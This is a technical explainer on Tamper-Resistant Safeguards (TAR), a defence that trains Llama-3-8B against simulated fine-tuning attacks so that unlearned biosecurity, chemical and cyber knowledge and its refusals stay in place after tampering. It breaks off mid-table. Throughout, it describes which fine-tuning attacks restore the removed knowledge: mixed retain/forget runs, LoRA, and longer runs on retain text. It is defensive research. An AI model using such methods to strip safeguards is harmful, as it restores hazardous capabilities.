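Even with the shortcut, running Algorithm 1 as written would take a lot of compute, because each outer step requires K separate attacks on a model with eight billion weights. If the defender wants one attack of every length from 1 to 64 steps, running them separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 fine-tuning steps for each update of the released weights.

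Tamirisa and colleagues run one 64-step attack and reuse the weights from each step, instead of running a separate attack of each length. The weights after step 10 are the same as those from a 10-step attack with the same settings, so one run supplies the weights for every attack length up to 64. This takes 64 steps, whereas separate attacks would take 2,080. The idea comes from snapshot ensembles, a technique that saves several versions of a model during one training run instead of training several models.

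These attacks are not independent, because they share the same attacker settings and order of training text. If one run is unusually weak, all the points taken from it tend to be weak. Training covers a wider variety of attacks only over many outer steps, as the program picks different attackers.

Trajectory reuse also explains why K is defined in two ways. In Algorithm 1, K is the number of attacks sampled in one outer step. In the experimental settings, K is the number of fine-tuning steps in a simulated attack, which is 64. The two numbers are the same if every point along a 64-step attack counts as an attack.

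Tamirisa and colleagues also save computation by calculating the tamper-resistance loss at only some points in the attack, for example after every fourth step. A 64-step attack then provides 16 losses, so the factor 1/K in Algorithm 1 has to be 1/16, not 1/64, for g_TR to remain an average.

TAR scores all the points from one attack on the same held-out batch, x_TR, so any difference in loss between them comes from the weights. If each point had a new batch, the loss could also rise from one point to the next because the new passages were harder to predict. Using a single batch therefore makes the gradient less noisy.

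The remaining measures save memory. TAR computes the gradient of the loss at each point immediately, adds it to g_TR and frees the memory. This gives the same result as adding up the losses from all the points and computing one gradient at the end, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Programmers can use that second method for smaller models, but it keeps the intermediate results for every point in memory until the end, which is not feasible for a model of this size on reasonable hardware.

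The program also splits the weights, gradients and optimizer data across the eight processors. Each processor adds up its part of g_TR and later applies it to its part of the original weights. Neither operation requires extra communication between processors.

The two loops need separate optimizers because each simulated attack starts with a fresh one, as a real attack would, while the defender's has to keep its data for the whole run. AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight, a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. For eight billion weights, at four bytes per number, that takes about 64 gigabytes. Before each attack, the program therefore moves the defender's optimizer data to main memory, which leaves more room on the graphics processors for the attacker's.

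### Settings and training load

For the three hazardous-knowledge domains, Tamirisa and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Outer steps | 750 |
| Outer optimizer and learning rate | ScheduleFree AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Length of a simulated attack | 64 steps |
| Simulated attackers | six per domain, all using AdamW to change all of the model's weights |
| Attacker's learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
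| Attacker's batch size | 64 passages |
| λ_TR | 4.0 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, 3.0 for chemical security |
| λ_retain | 1.0 |
| Hardware | eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each |

A full run updates the weights that the defender will release 750 times, once per outer step. With one 64-step attack per outer step, the run contains 750 × 64 = 48,000 simulated attack steps. At 64 passages per step, the simulated attacks process about 3.1 million passages, many of them repeatedly. If the program computes the tamper-resistance loss after every fourth attack step, that adds 12,000 gradient computations, and the retain loss adds at least 750 more.

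The simulated attacks together take about as much computation as 96 of the 500-step test attacks, and the defender runs them once per model. Longer simulated attacks make the safeguard last longer under fine-tuning, but doubling their length would double the number of attack steps. In the code repository, Tamirisa and colleagues recommend at least the same eight processors for models of about this size. They also say that the computation required is an obstacle to using TAR on larger models.

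A similar method for image generators gives some idea of how much longer this training takes than ordinary safety training. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) first trained a model to protect images, then used simulated attacks of three or five updates to train that protection to resist tampering. One pass through the training data took about four times as long in the second phase as in the first. Passes with five simulated updates took about a third longer than passes with three, so the time grew more slowly than the number of updates. TAR simulates 64 updates on a much larger model, so the factor of four may not apply to it.

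Some programs called TAR run far fewer simulated attack steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against tampering, includes two versions. One copies the original code. The other comes from the code of a different defense, T-Vaccine, and its simulated attacker takes one step of plain stochastic gradient descent instead of 64 steps of AdamW. Over 750 outer steps, that would be 750 simulated attack steps instead of 48,000. A poor result for the one-step version is therefore weak evidence against TAR as Tamirisa and colleagues designed it.

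## Choosing what the defender optimizes after each simulated attack

For hazardous knowledge, the obvious tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the attacker's loss. The attacker trains the model to predict biology text well, so the defender could look for starting weights from which the model still predicts that text badly after the attack.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues took this approach in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) with meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the method that inspired TAR. They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognize people's professions from short biographies while making it hard to fine-tune the model to recognize their gender. After fine-tuning on gender labels, the protected model did about as well as a randomly initialized one. However, the gender task has only two possible answers, whereas Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary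 of 128,256.

### Why reversing the attacker's loss works badly

The attacker's loss is cross-entropy. At each position in a text, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.61 when p is 0.01, and 13.8 when p is one in a million. It has no upper limit, so a defender who tries to maximize it can always increase it further.

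The gradient also doesn't shrink as the defender raises the loss. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a related method for image models, derives this for the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the right answer's logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Its size is 0.03 when p is 0.97 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. In ordinary training the updates therefore get smaller as the model improves, but a defender who raises the loss gets larger gradients the closer the model comes to complete failure. The paper shows five failed runs with image classifiers, in which the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

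Tamirisa and colleagues also found that training diverged when they reversed the cross-entropy loss for a language model, and changing the training settings did not fix it. They then clamped the loss at log(128256), or about 11.76, which is the cross-entropy of a model that gives every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability. Once a token's loss reaches this value, its gradient is zero and training stops raising it.

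Clamping limits the divergence, but the model still learned to make the attacker's loss very high only during the first few attack steps. The loss then fell quickly and stayed low. A safeguard like this would delay a real attacker by only a few steps.

Averaging alone does not explain this pattern, because the loss at each point is clamped. Suppose the program scores 16 points along an attack. Without the clamp, a loss of 130 at the first point and 2 at each of the others would average 10, the same as a loss of 10 at every point. A high loss at the first point is probably easier to achieve, because the attacker has had less time to undo the defender's changes. With the clamp, the first point can contribute at most 11.76, and the average falls to 2.6. The clamped objective therefore strongly rewards raising the later losses, but training still failed to raise them, so something else about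 cross-entropy must make it a poor target.

### Entropy as the alternative

For knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose to maximize the entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

H(p) = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens have the same probability. TAR uses negative entropy because training minimizes the tamper-resistance loss.

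A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the difference from cross-entropy:

| Prediction | Right token | Each wrong token | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Minimizing negated cross-entropy favors the confidently wrong prediction (−4.61) over the uniform one (−1.39), while minimizing negative entropy favors the uniform prediction (−1.39) over the confidently wrong one (−0.17). Clamping the cross-entropy at log(4), or 1.39, gives both predictions the same loss, so the defender has no reason to move from a confident mistake to uncertainty.

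Confident mistakes may be easy for an attacker to undo. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that training can raise cross-entropy either by lowering the right token's logit or by raising the logit of another token that already dominates. The second way hides the knowledge without removing it. Suppose the right token has a logit of 3 and the three others have 0, so the right token's probability is 0.87. Raising one wrong logit to 8 cuts that probability to 0.007 and raises the cross-entropy from 0.14 to 5.0. But the right token still has the second-highest logit, so an attacker can recover the original prediction by lowering the one inflated logit.

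This trick can't produce high entropy, which requires all the logits to be nearly equal. The trick plausibly explains why the attacker recovered so quickly from the clamped loss, although Tamirisa and colleagues did not test this. They wanted to flatten the attacker's loss curve at a high value, but reversing the cross-entropy mostly raised the curve's starting point.

Entropy also solves the problem of the missing limit. For Llama 3 it cannot exceed log(128256), about 11.76, and it reaches that maximum, where its gradient is zero, when the prediction is exactly uniform. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also 11.76, whichever token is correct, so the attacked model is guaranteed to predict the forget-set text very badly.

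### What happened over 750 outer steps

To compare the two losses, Tamirisa and colleagues ran stage two for 750 outer steps with clamped negative cross-entropy and for 750 with negative entropy, and plotted the attacker's loss during the simulated attacks. With cross-entropy, the defender affected only the early part of each attack. With entropy, the attacker made progress early in training, but by the end of training its loss stayed high through all 64 steps of the attack. The later experiments on longer attacks test how long the loss stays high beyond the 64 steps used in training.

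This is good evidence that the choice of loss matters, because TAR depends on how much of the attack the defender can block. But the evidence is about training losses, and a high loss on biology text doesn't guarantee a low score on WMDP. WMDP is multiple choice, so a model whose prediction is almost uniform can still answer correctly by ranking the right letter slightly above the others.

Maximizing entropy produces a tamper-resistant safeguard only when the defender measures entropy after an attack. As a baseline, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to maximize entropy on the forget set without simulating any attacks. Before tampering, forget accuracy was 33.2% in biosecurity and 28.7% in cybersecurity. In chemical security it was 50.0%, no lower than the 47.8% scored by the model without a safeguard. Fine-tuning attacks then brought average accuracy in biosecurity back up to 65.8%.

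### Whether entropy is always the better choice

Sondej and colleagues tested both losses in MUDMAN, a later method that also computes the defender's gradient on a model that a simulated attacker has fine-tuned. Negative cross-entropy worked best when they measured the model's loss on forget-set text after relearning, while negative entropy worked best when they measured accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The first result is unsurprising, since a method that trains for high cross-entropy should do well on a test of cross-entropy. The second supports TAR's choice of negative entropy, since TAR is also evaluated on WMDP accuracy.

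MUDMAN also rescales each of the defender's gradients to a fixed size and discards the parts that would hurt performance on the retain set. Both steps should make cross-entropy safer to use, because larger gradients can no longer produce larger updates. Some of the trouble Tamirisa and colleagues had with cross-entropy may therefore come from the rest of their training procedure.

Raising cross-entropy has also worked during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on text with medical documents filtered out, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. With a model of about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the loss of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability fell only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi did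 not simulate attacks during training, so there were no early attack steps for the training to exploit, and the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps could repair some of the damage.

Entropy has a weakness of its own, which Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe for ordinary unlearning. Plain entropy maximization keeps adjusting tokens about which the model is already very uncertain. Those adjustments gain little, and they can disturb parts of the model that harmless text also depends on. BLADE replaces the loss with

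max(0, τ · log V − H(p))

where V is the size of the vocabulary and τ is a number between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.9, the loss for Llama 3 reaches zero at an entropy of about 10.6, and the program leaves that token alone. No single token can then have a probability above about 13%.

TAR has no such threshold, and it loses much more general knowledge than ordinary unlearning methods do. A threshold might reduce that loss. But a probability of 13% is more than enough to make the right token the model's first choice out of 128,256, so a defender would have to choose τ carefully.

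Uncertainty is a sensible target for knowledge because the defender doesn't want any particular continuation of a text on pathogens. For refusal, the defender can specify a good answer, so TAR uses a preference loss that favours refusals over harmful replies. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* uses a simpler loss, ordinary cross-entropy, to train the attacked model to predict safe replies. During the simulated attack, the model's loss on harmful replies also stayed higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, although the defender's objective didn't include this.

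### How the earlier methods did on Llama 3

MLAC and SOPHON both train against simulated fine-tuning, but neither was designed for autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. Tamirisa and colleagues built versions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and named them MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR. MLAC-AR uses the negated cross-entropy with the clamp at 11.76.

SOPHON-AR has the defender minimize inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − p), which Deng and colleagues designed to avoid the divergence they had seen. As the right answer becomes less likely, both the loss and its gradient approach zero. In the four-token example, the loss is 3.51 for the confidently right prediction, 0.29 for the uniform one and 0.01 for the confidently wrong one, so the defender still gains slightly by making the model confidently wrong rather than uncertain. Deng and colleagues used this loss and a second one more than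 200 times without seeing any instability.

The table gives the results in percent. The post-attack column is an average over the suite of fine-tuning attacks.

| Domain | Method | Retain accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, post-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | MLAC-AR | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
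| Chemical security | MLAC-AR | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | MLAC-AR | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4 | 24.6 | 30.4 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR beats MLAC-AR on all three measures in every domain. After attacks, the gap is 15.4 points in biosecurity and 6.5 points in each of the other two domains. MLAC-AR does more damage to general knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, where its retain accuracy is 24.7 points below TAR's. Still, training against simulated attacks seems to help even with a poor loss, since MLAC-AR reaches 50.6% in biosecurity after the attacks, well below the 61% to 66% that unlearning methods without simulated attacks reach after the same suite.

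SOPHON-AR has the lowest post-attack accuracy in biosecurity and chemistry, but the model is unusable because its retain accuracy is close to chance in all three domains.

The original SOPHON did not have this problem. Deng and colleagues' protected image classifier kept 96.2% accuracy on its own task, down from 99.6%. After 20 passes through the training images for a forbidden ten-class task, it scored at most 15.2% on that task with their default optimizer, against about 85% for the unprotected classifier. With 30 more passes and Adam, which is closer to what TAR's attackers use, it reached 75.6%. Either the method does not carry over to large language models or the version tested on them was poor, and the results don't show which.

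The same doubt applies to MLAC-AR. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted and tuned both competitors themselves, and people usually know best how to tune their own method. They report extensive tuning for SOPHON-AR and a search over many settings for MLAC-AR, which is more than many papers do for a baseline. But the original MLAC included a correction for a problem similar to the confidently wrong prediction. If there are two possible answers and a model is always wrong, anyone can get the right answer by flipping its output. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker recalibrate the output before they computed the defender's loss. The description of MLAC-AR mentions only the negated loss and the clamp, not this recalibration.

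The choice of loss matters even more for SOPHON. Deng and colleagues' second loss pulls the prediction toward a uniform distribution, which also minimizes TAR's entropy loss. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted only the inverse cross-entropy loss, so their comparison leaves out the version of SOPHON most similar to TAR.

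## Applying TAR to biosecurity, chemical and cyber knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate TAR model for each of the three hazardous-knowledge domains. All three started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and went through both stages, with negative entropy as the tamper-resistance loss. They differ in their forget-set text and simulated attackers, and the chemistry model also uses a different weight on the tamper-resistance loss. A developer would presumably want one model that restricts all three domains, but each of these models restricts only one, so the results don't measure how much general ability such a model would lose.

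### The text for each domain

For biosecurity, the forget data combines the 7,558 passages on cellular biology from the Pile with Camel-AI Biology, a collection of biology problems and solutions that a language model wrote. Tamirisa and colleagues packed the Camel entries into 54,258 passages, each about 188 words long and at most 256 tokens. Camel text therefore makes up about seven eighths of the combined data.

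They also kept a much larger collection out of TAR's training and used it to attack the finished models. This is the biosecurity forget set that Li and colleagues built for WMDP from the PubMed papers that the question writers had used as source material. It gave 598,933 passages and is closer to the exam questions than any other biology text in the experiments.

For chemical security, the researchers used a private collection of text on hazardous chemistry and did not report its size. Keeping such text private is sensible, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the training or most of the attacks.

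For cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues collected write-ups from CTFtime, a website about capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams look for flaws deliberately planted in practice systems. Many teams later publish write-ups explaining how they solved each problem. After dropping very short entries and failed downloads, the researchers had slightly over 18,000 write-ups, some as recent as 2024. The subject matches WMDP fairly well, since Li and colleagues emphasized questions about finding vulnerabilities and reading code. But WMDP also includes questions about specific security tools and other stages of an attack, which competition write-ups may cover less evenly.

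TAR uses the same retain set of Pile text and Magpie-Align instructions for all three domains. None of this data was chosen to protect knowledge of harmless chemistry or computer security. Retain accuracy would not show much damage there, because it excludes the MMLU subjects related to the restricted domain. Li and colleagues saw this kind of damage with RMU on another model. Accuracy held up well on college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the restricted ones.

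Tamirisa and colleagues split each forget set 80/20. In biosecurity, they split the Pile and Camel passages separately and then combined the matching parts, which gives about 49,500 passages for the simulated attackers and 12,400 for the tamper-resistance loss. In cybersecurity, the split gives roughly 14,400 and 3,600 write-ups. A 64-step attack with 64 passages per step uses 4,096 passages, so no single simulated attack uses all the text available to it.

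### Six simulated attackers per domain

Each domain has three choices of training text for the attacker, and each choice comes with two learning rates, which makes six attackers.

| Domain | Training text for the simulated attackers |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Pile forget text; Camel forget text; retain text followed by Pile forget text |
| Chemical security | Forget text; retain text; retain text followed by forget text |
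| Cybersecurity | Forget text; retain text; retain text followed by forget text |

Training only on forget text is the obvious attack, since someone who wants a model to know more biology would train it on biology. The attacks that use only retain text test whether harmless training can also bring the knowledge back. This could happen if the safeguard blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights, because any further training might disturb the block. Ordinary users could then remove the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to their own work.

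The mixed attackers start on retain text and switch to forget text partway through. The program draws the switching point at random from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 3, so the defender can't rely on the harmful text arriving at a particular step. The distribution has a mean of two thirds, which puts the switch around step 43 of a 64-step attack on average, and usually between steps 33 and 52.

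If the program picks the six attackers equally often, each one appears about 125 times in 750 outer steps. All six train the same way apart from the learning rate, so the simulated attacks differ much more in their text than in their training method.

The weight on the tamper-resistance loss, λ_TR, is 3 in chemistry and 4 in the other two domains, and Tamirisa and colleagues don't explain the difference. In biosecurity, they also trained a model with λ_TR at 1. Raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered retain accuracy, which measures general knowledge, by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%. It lowered average accuracy on the biosecurity questions after attack by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%. With the weight at 1, retain accuracy was 2.8 points higher than in the model with only Random Mapping, so stage two can apparently repair some of the damage from stage one when the tamper-resistance loss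 counts for less. The settings used for the main results strongly favor durability over general knowledge, and a developer could reasonably choose otherwise.

### The four comparison methods

Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with four methods that do not simulate attacks:

- Max Entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on forget-set text, and to predict retain-set text normally.
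- Min Posterior lowers the probability of the correct next token on forget-set text by minimizing −log(1 − p), and ignores a token once its probability falls below one in 128,256.
- LLMU raises the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set and also trains the model to give random responses to that material.
- RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random target, while holding its activations on harmless text near their original values.

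*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), which introduced LLMU, argues that raising the loss directly is the most efficient approach when a developer knows what the model should not produce but has no example of a good answer. It also argues that large models have enough capacity to tolerate such a coarse method. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the original method as including a further term that keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues replaced this term with the ordinary next-token loss on retain text to save memory, and report comparable performance.

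Tamirisa and colleagues tuned Max Entropy, Min Posterior and LLMU by searching over 16 combinations of learning rate, training length and warmup, and settled on 600 training steps. They left RMU out of that search and ran it for 250 steps. In biosecurity, however, RMU trained on Li and colleagues' own forget set, which Tamirisa and colleagues held back from TAR for testing. If that affected the comparison, it should have helped RMU.

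None of the four methods was designed to survive fine-tuning, and all of them need far less compute than TAR. Outperforming them shows that ordinary unlearning does not resist tampering by default. The adapted versions of MLAC and SOPHON were closer competitors.

### Results

The table gives accuracies in percent from the final version of the paper. The post-attack column is an average over 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other domains, with each attack run three times. The last column is calculated from the others.

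| Domain | Method | Retain accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, post-attack | Share of original ability after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | No added safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 100% |
| | Max Entropy | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 | 90% |
| | Min Posterior | 65.6 | 50.4 | 66.0 | 90% |
| | LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 | 80% |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 88% |
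| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 22% |
| Chemical security | No added safeguard | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 100% |
| | Max Entropy | 67.5 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 91% |
| | Min Posterior | 66.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 99% |
| | LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 | 85% |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 92% |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 9% |
| Cybersecurity | No added safeguard | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 100% |
| | Max Entropy | 66.5 | 28.7 | 41.7 | 78% |
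| | Min Posterior | 66.6 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 79% |
| | LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 76% |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 80% |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 17% |

The last column puts the three domains on a common scale. It divides the attacked model's lead over guessing by the original model's lead over guessing:

share = (post-attack accuracy − 25) / (accuracy without safeguard − 25)

For TAR in biosecurity, this share is (35.2 − 25) / (70.5 − 25) = 10.2 / 45.5, or about 22%. For RMU it is 39.9 / 45.5, or about 88%. If the safeguard had removed all of the original ability, the share would equal the portion that the attacks restored.

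By this measure, attackers recovered most of the restricted knowledge from every model except TAR's. LLMU was the most durable of the four comparison methods in all three domains, but its post-attack accuracy was still 26.1 points higher than TAR's in biosecurity, 17.2 points higher in chemistry and 12.7 points higher in cybersecurity. These gaps are too large to be explained by random seeds or poor tuning of the other methods.

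The share includes any ability the model already had at release. TAR's biosecurity model scored 28.1% before any attack, which is about 7% of the original lead over guessing, so the attacks added about 16 percentage points of the 22%. In chemistry, the average score after attack is lower than the score at release, so on average the attacks restored nothing. The 9% there is what remained of the model's lead at release, when its score was already barely distinguishable from guessing.

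Tamirisa and colleagues report that 18 of the 26 biosecurity attacks ended at 30% accuracy or less and the other eight at 43% or more, so the average of 22% also doesn't describe a typical attack. A real attacker would choose one of the eight more successful attacks.

Before any attack, TAR has no clear advantage. RMU and LLMU bring accuracy down to between 27.5% and 31.2% in every domain, close to TAR's results. Min Posterior is a poor safeguard even at release, leaving accuracy at 50.4% in biosecurity and almost unchanged in chemistry, so its results after attack are weak evidence of how durable it is. A company that keeps its weights private and only has to worry about people prompting the model would get about the same protection on this benchmark from RMU, with much less damage to the model.

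That damage is the main argument against TAR. TAR lowered retain accuracy by 12.6 points in biosecurity, 11.7 in chemistry and 7.5 in cybersecurity, an average of 10.6, compared with average losses of 1.2 for RMU and 1.7 for LLMU. MMLU questions also have four options, so with the same correction for guessing, the TAR models lost 30%, 27% and 17% of the original model's lead over chance on general knowledge. Tests other than MMLU show further losses.

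The cybersecurity model has the best balance of the three, with the smallest loss of general knowledge and a release score of 23.6%, which is within the range expected from guessing. Knowledge of security competitions may be easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than cellular biology is, since few other subjects use text that looks like a competition write-up. The TAR experiments don't test that explanation.

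### Why chemistry and cybersecurity are weaker tests

Judged by the shares alone, TAR protects chemistry best and biosecurity worst, but the chemistry and cybersecurity tests are easier to pass and harder to interpret. The low starting scores and, in chemistry, the small number of questions are only some of the reasons.

The most important limitation is in the attack data. In biosecurity, two of the 26 test attacks used held-back WMDP text that TAR had never encountered in training. Tamirisa and colleagues could not find held-out text of similar quality for chemistry and cybersecurity, so they dropped those attacks and ran 24, all using the same datasets as the simulated attackers. A real attacker would probably use different text, and these results can't show whether the safeguard would hold against it. Both biosecurity attacks with unfamiliar text ended at 24%, which is encouraging, but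 this is evidence from only one domain.

The simulated attackers in chemistry and cybersecurity also cover more of the test attacks, because they include training on retain text alone and the biosecurity attackers do not. All three models faced test attacks with optimizers that no simulated attacker had used, but only the biosecurity model also faced unfamiliar text.

The cybersecurity attacks also seem to be weak in themselves. Min Posterior lowered accuracy there only from 46.4% to 41.8%, and training on competition write-ups recovered almost none of that loss, with accuracy averaging 41.9% after 24 attacks. All four comparison methods ended between 41% and 43%, whether they started from 28% or 42%. Perhaps the attacks damage the model about as much as they help it, or perhaps the write-ups contain little of what the WMDP questions cover. Either way, 41% or 42% looks like the most these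 attacks can usually achieve. If that were the ceiling instead of 46.4%, TAR's share in cybersecurity would rise from 17% to about 22%, the same as in biosecurity.

In chemistry, by contrast, several attacks on the comparison models ended at 54% to 56%, well above the 47.8% of the model with no safeguard. The models may have learned something new from the private chemistry text, in which case 47.8% is too low a reference point for a successful attack. Another chemistry attack left all five models between 23% and 32%, including the Max Entropy model, which had started at 50.0%. Low scores from an attack that damages every model aren't evidence that any one of them is well protected, but they still count toward the average like the scores from other attacks.

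The strongest single attacks also did much better than the averages suggest. They reached 38% accuracy in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity, which is well below the 68% reached in biosecurity but still recovers 57% and 51% of the original model's lead over guessing. TAR therefore lost about half of its protection against these attacks in the two domains where its averages look best.

Chemistry also may not be a sensible domain for unlearning. Li and colleagues applied RMU only to biosecurity and cybersecurity. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazards but were less sure that removing the knowledge would be worth the loss of general ability. TAR lowered retain accuracy by 11.7 points to suppress chemistry accuracy that had been 22.8 points above chance.

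Most of the evidence for TAR therefore comes from biosecurity, where its results are also least favorable. Biosecurity has the widest gap between the score from guessing and the original score, the most varied attacks and the only test on unfamiliar text.

### Repairing a failure

Tamirisa and colleagues later added the mixed attackers to the biosecurity set because attacks that combined retain text with forget text had broken earlier versions of the method. To measure the effect, they compared a model trained with the mixed attackers to one trained without them.

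| Simulated attackers | Mixed test attacks | All 26 test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixed attackers | 58.7 | 44.9 |
| With mixed attackers | 29.7 | 35.2 |

The figures are average percent accuracies on the WMDP biosecurity questions after attack. Mixed attacks restored the model to 74% of its original lead over guessing when training left out the mixed attackers, and to 10% when training included them.

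Protection carried over to a version of the attack that differed from the one used in training. The simulated version lasts 64 steps and goes from retain text to forget text, while the test version lasts 500 steps and uses them in the opposite order.

The repair also seems to have helped against other attacks. Only two of the 26 test attacks are mixed, so a 29-point improvement on those two lowers the overall average by 2.2 points. The average fell by 9.7 points, so the other 24 attacks must have ended about 8 points lower on average. Perhaps a mixed attack moves the weights to places that the other simulated attackers never reach, so the defender learns to keep a larger region safe. Some of the difference could also be ordinary variation between two training runs. The comparison gives no retain accuracy for the model without mixed attackers, so the repair may have reduced general knowledge,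 a loss that the table wouldn't show.

Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR can be patched against specific attacks, and suggest that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. The experiment supports the first claim. A developer who finds a successful attack before release has a reasonable chance of defending against it by adding a short version of the attack to the training set, without redesigning the method.

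The second claim is much less certain, and even the mixed attack gives some reason for caution. The chemistry model was also trained against mixed attackers, but one of its two mixed test attacks ended at 38%, matching the best result of any attack in that domain, while the other ended at 23%. The two attacks differed only in learning rate, and both learning rates were in the training set.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to find an attack before it can be patched. Tamirisa and colleagues knew which attack had succeeded, trained against a version of it, and then tested on the same type of attack. That measures how well TAR learns to resist a known threat, but it doesn't estimate how many unknown ones remain. The final biosecurity model still had several weaknesses of the same sort. For example, no simulated attacker used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices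 and leaves the original weights fixed, and the two attacks that did use it ended at 68% and 62%.

Later work found a successful attack that was closer to those used in training. In the original tests, both biosecurity attacks that used only retain text had failed, leaving accuracy at 24%. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the released model on the same retain text, but for longer and with a different learning-rate schedule, and recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. A defender could add this variant to the training set, but there are far too many combinations of text, schedule, optimizer and attack length to cover individually, and each added attacker either lengthens training or leaves fewer of the 750 outer steps for the rest. Copies that people downloaded before anyone found the flaw would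 also remain vulnerable.

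## Applying TAR to refusal of harmful requests

For refusal, TAR aims to produce a model that still declines harmful requests after an attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most of them, so Tamirisa and colleagues started training directly with the simulated attacks.

The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the rejected replies in Anthropic-HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. The rejected replies are only rough examples of harmful behavior, since people can also reject a reply for being unhelpful. For the defender's loss, Tamirisa and colleagues paired harmful replies with refusals, using the part of the collection reserved for testing.

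### A loss that rewards preferring the refusal

The tamper-resistance loss is the one from direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to RLHF, which usually trains a separate model to score replies and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO trains directly on pairs of replies, with this loss:

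L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here x is a request, y_w is the preferred reply (in TAR, a refusal) and y_l is the other reply (in TAR, a harmful one). π_θ(y | x) is the model's probability of the whole reply y given x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model. E is the average over pairs. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that controls how far training moves the model from the reference.

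TAR computes π_θ with the attacked weights. The reference model is the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its probabilities never change, so Tamirisa and colleagues computed them once before training and did not have to keep a second model in memory.

The table shows how the loss behaves for a single pair, with β set to 0.1 for illustration. The second and third columns give how much each reply's natural log-probability differs from its value under the reference model. A reply has many tokens, so small changes per token can add up to 10 or 20.

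| Attacked model | Change for refusal | Change for harmful reply | β × difference | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Harmful reply has gained | −10 | +20 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Refusal has gained | +10 | −20 | +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both have gained, refusal more | +50 | +20 | +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

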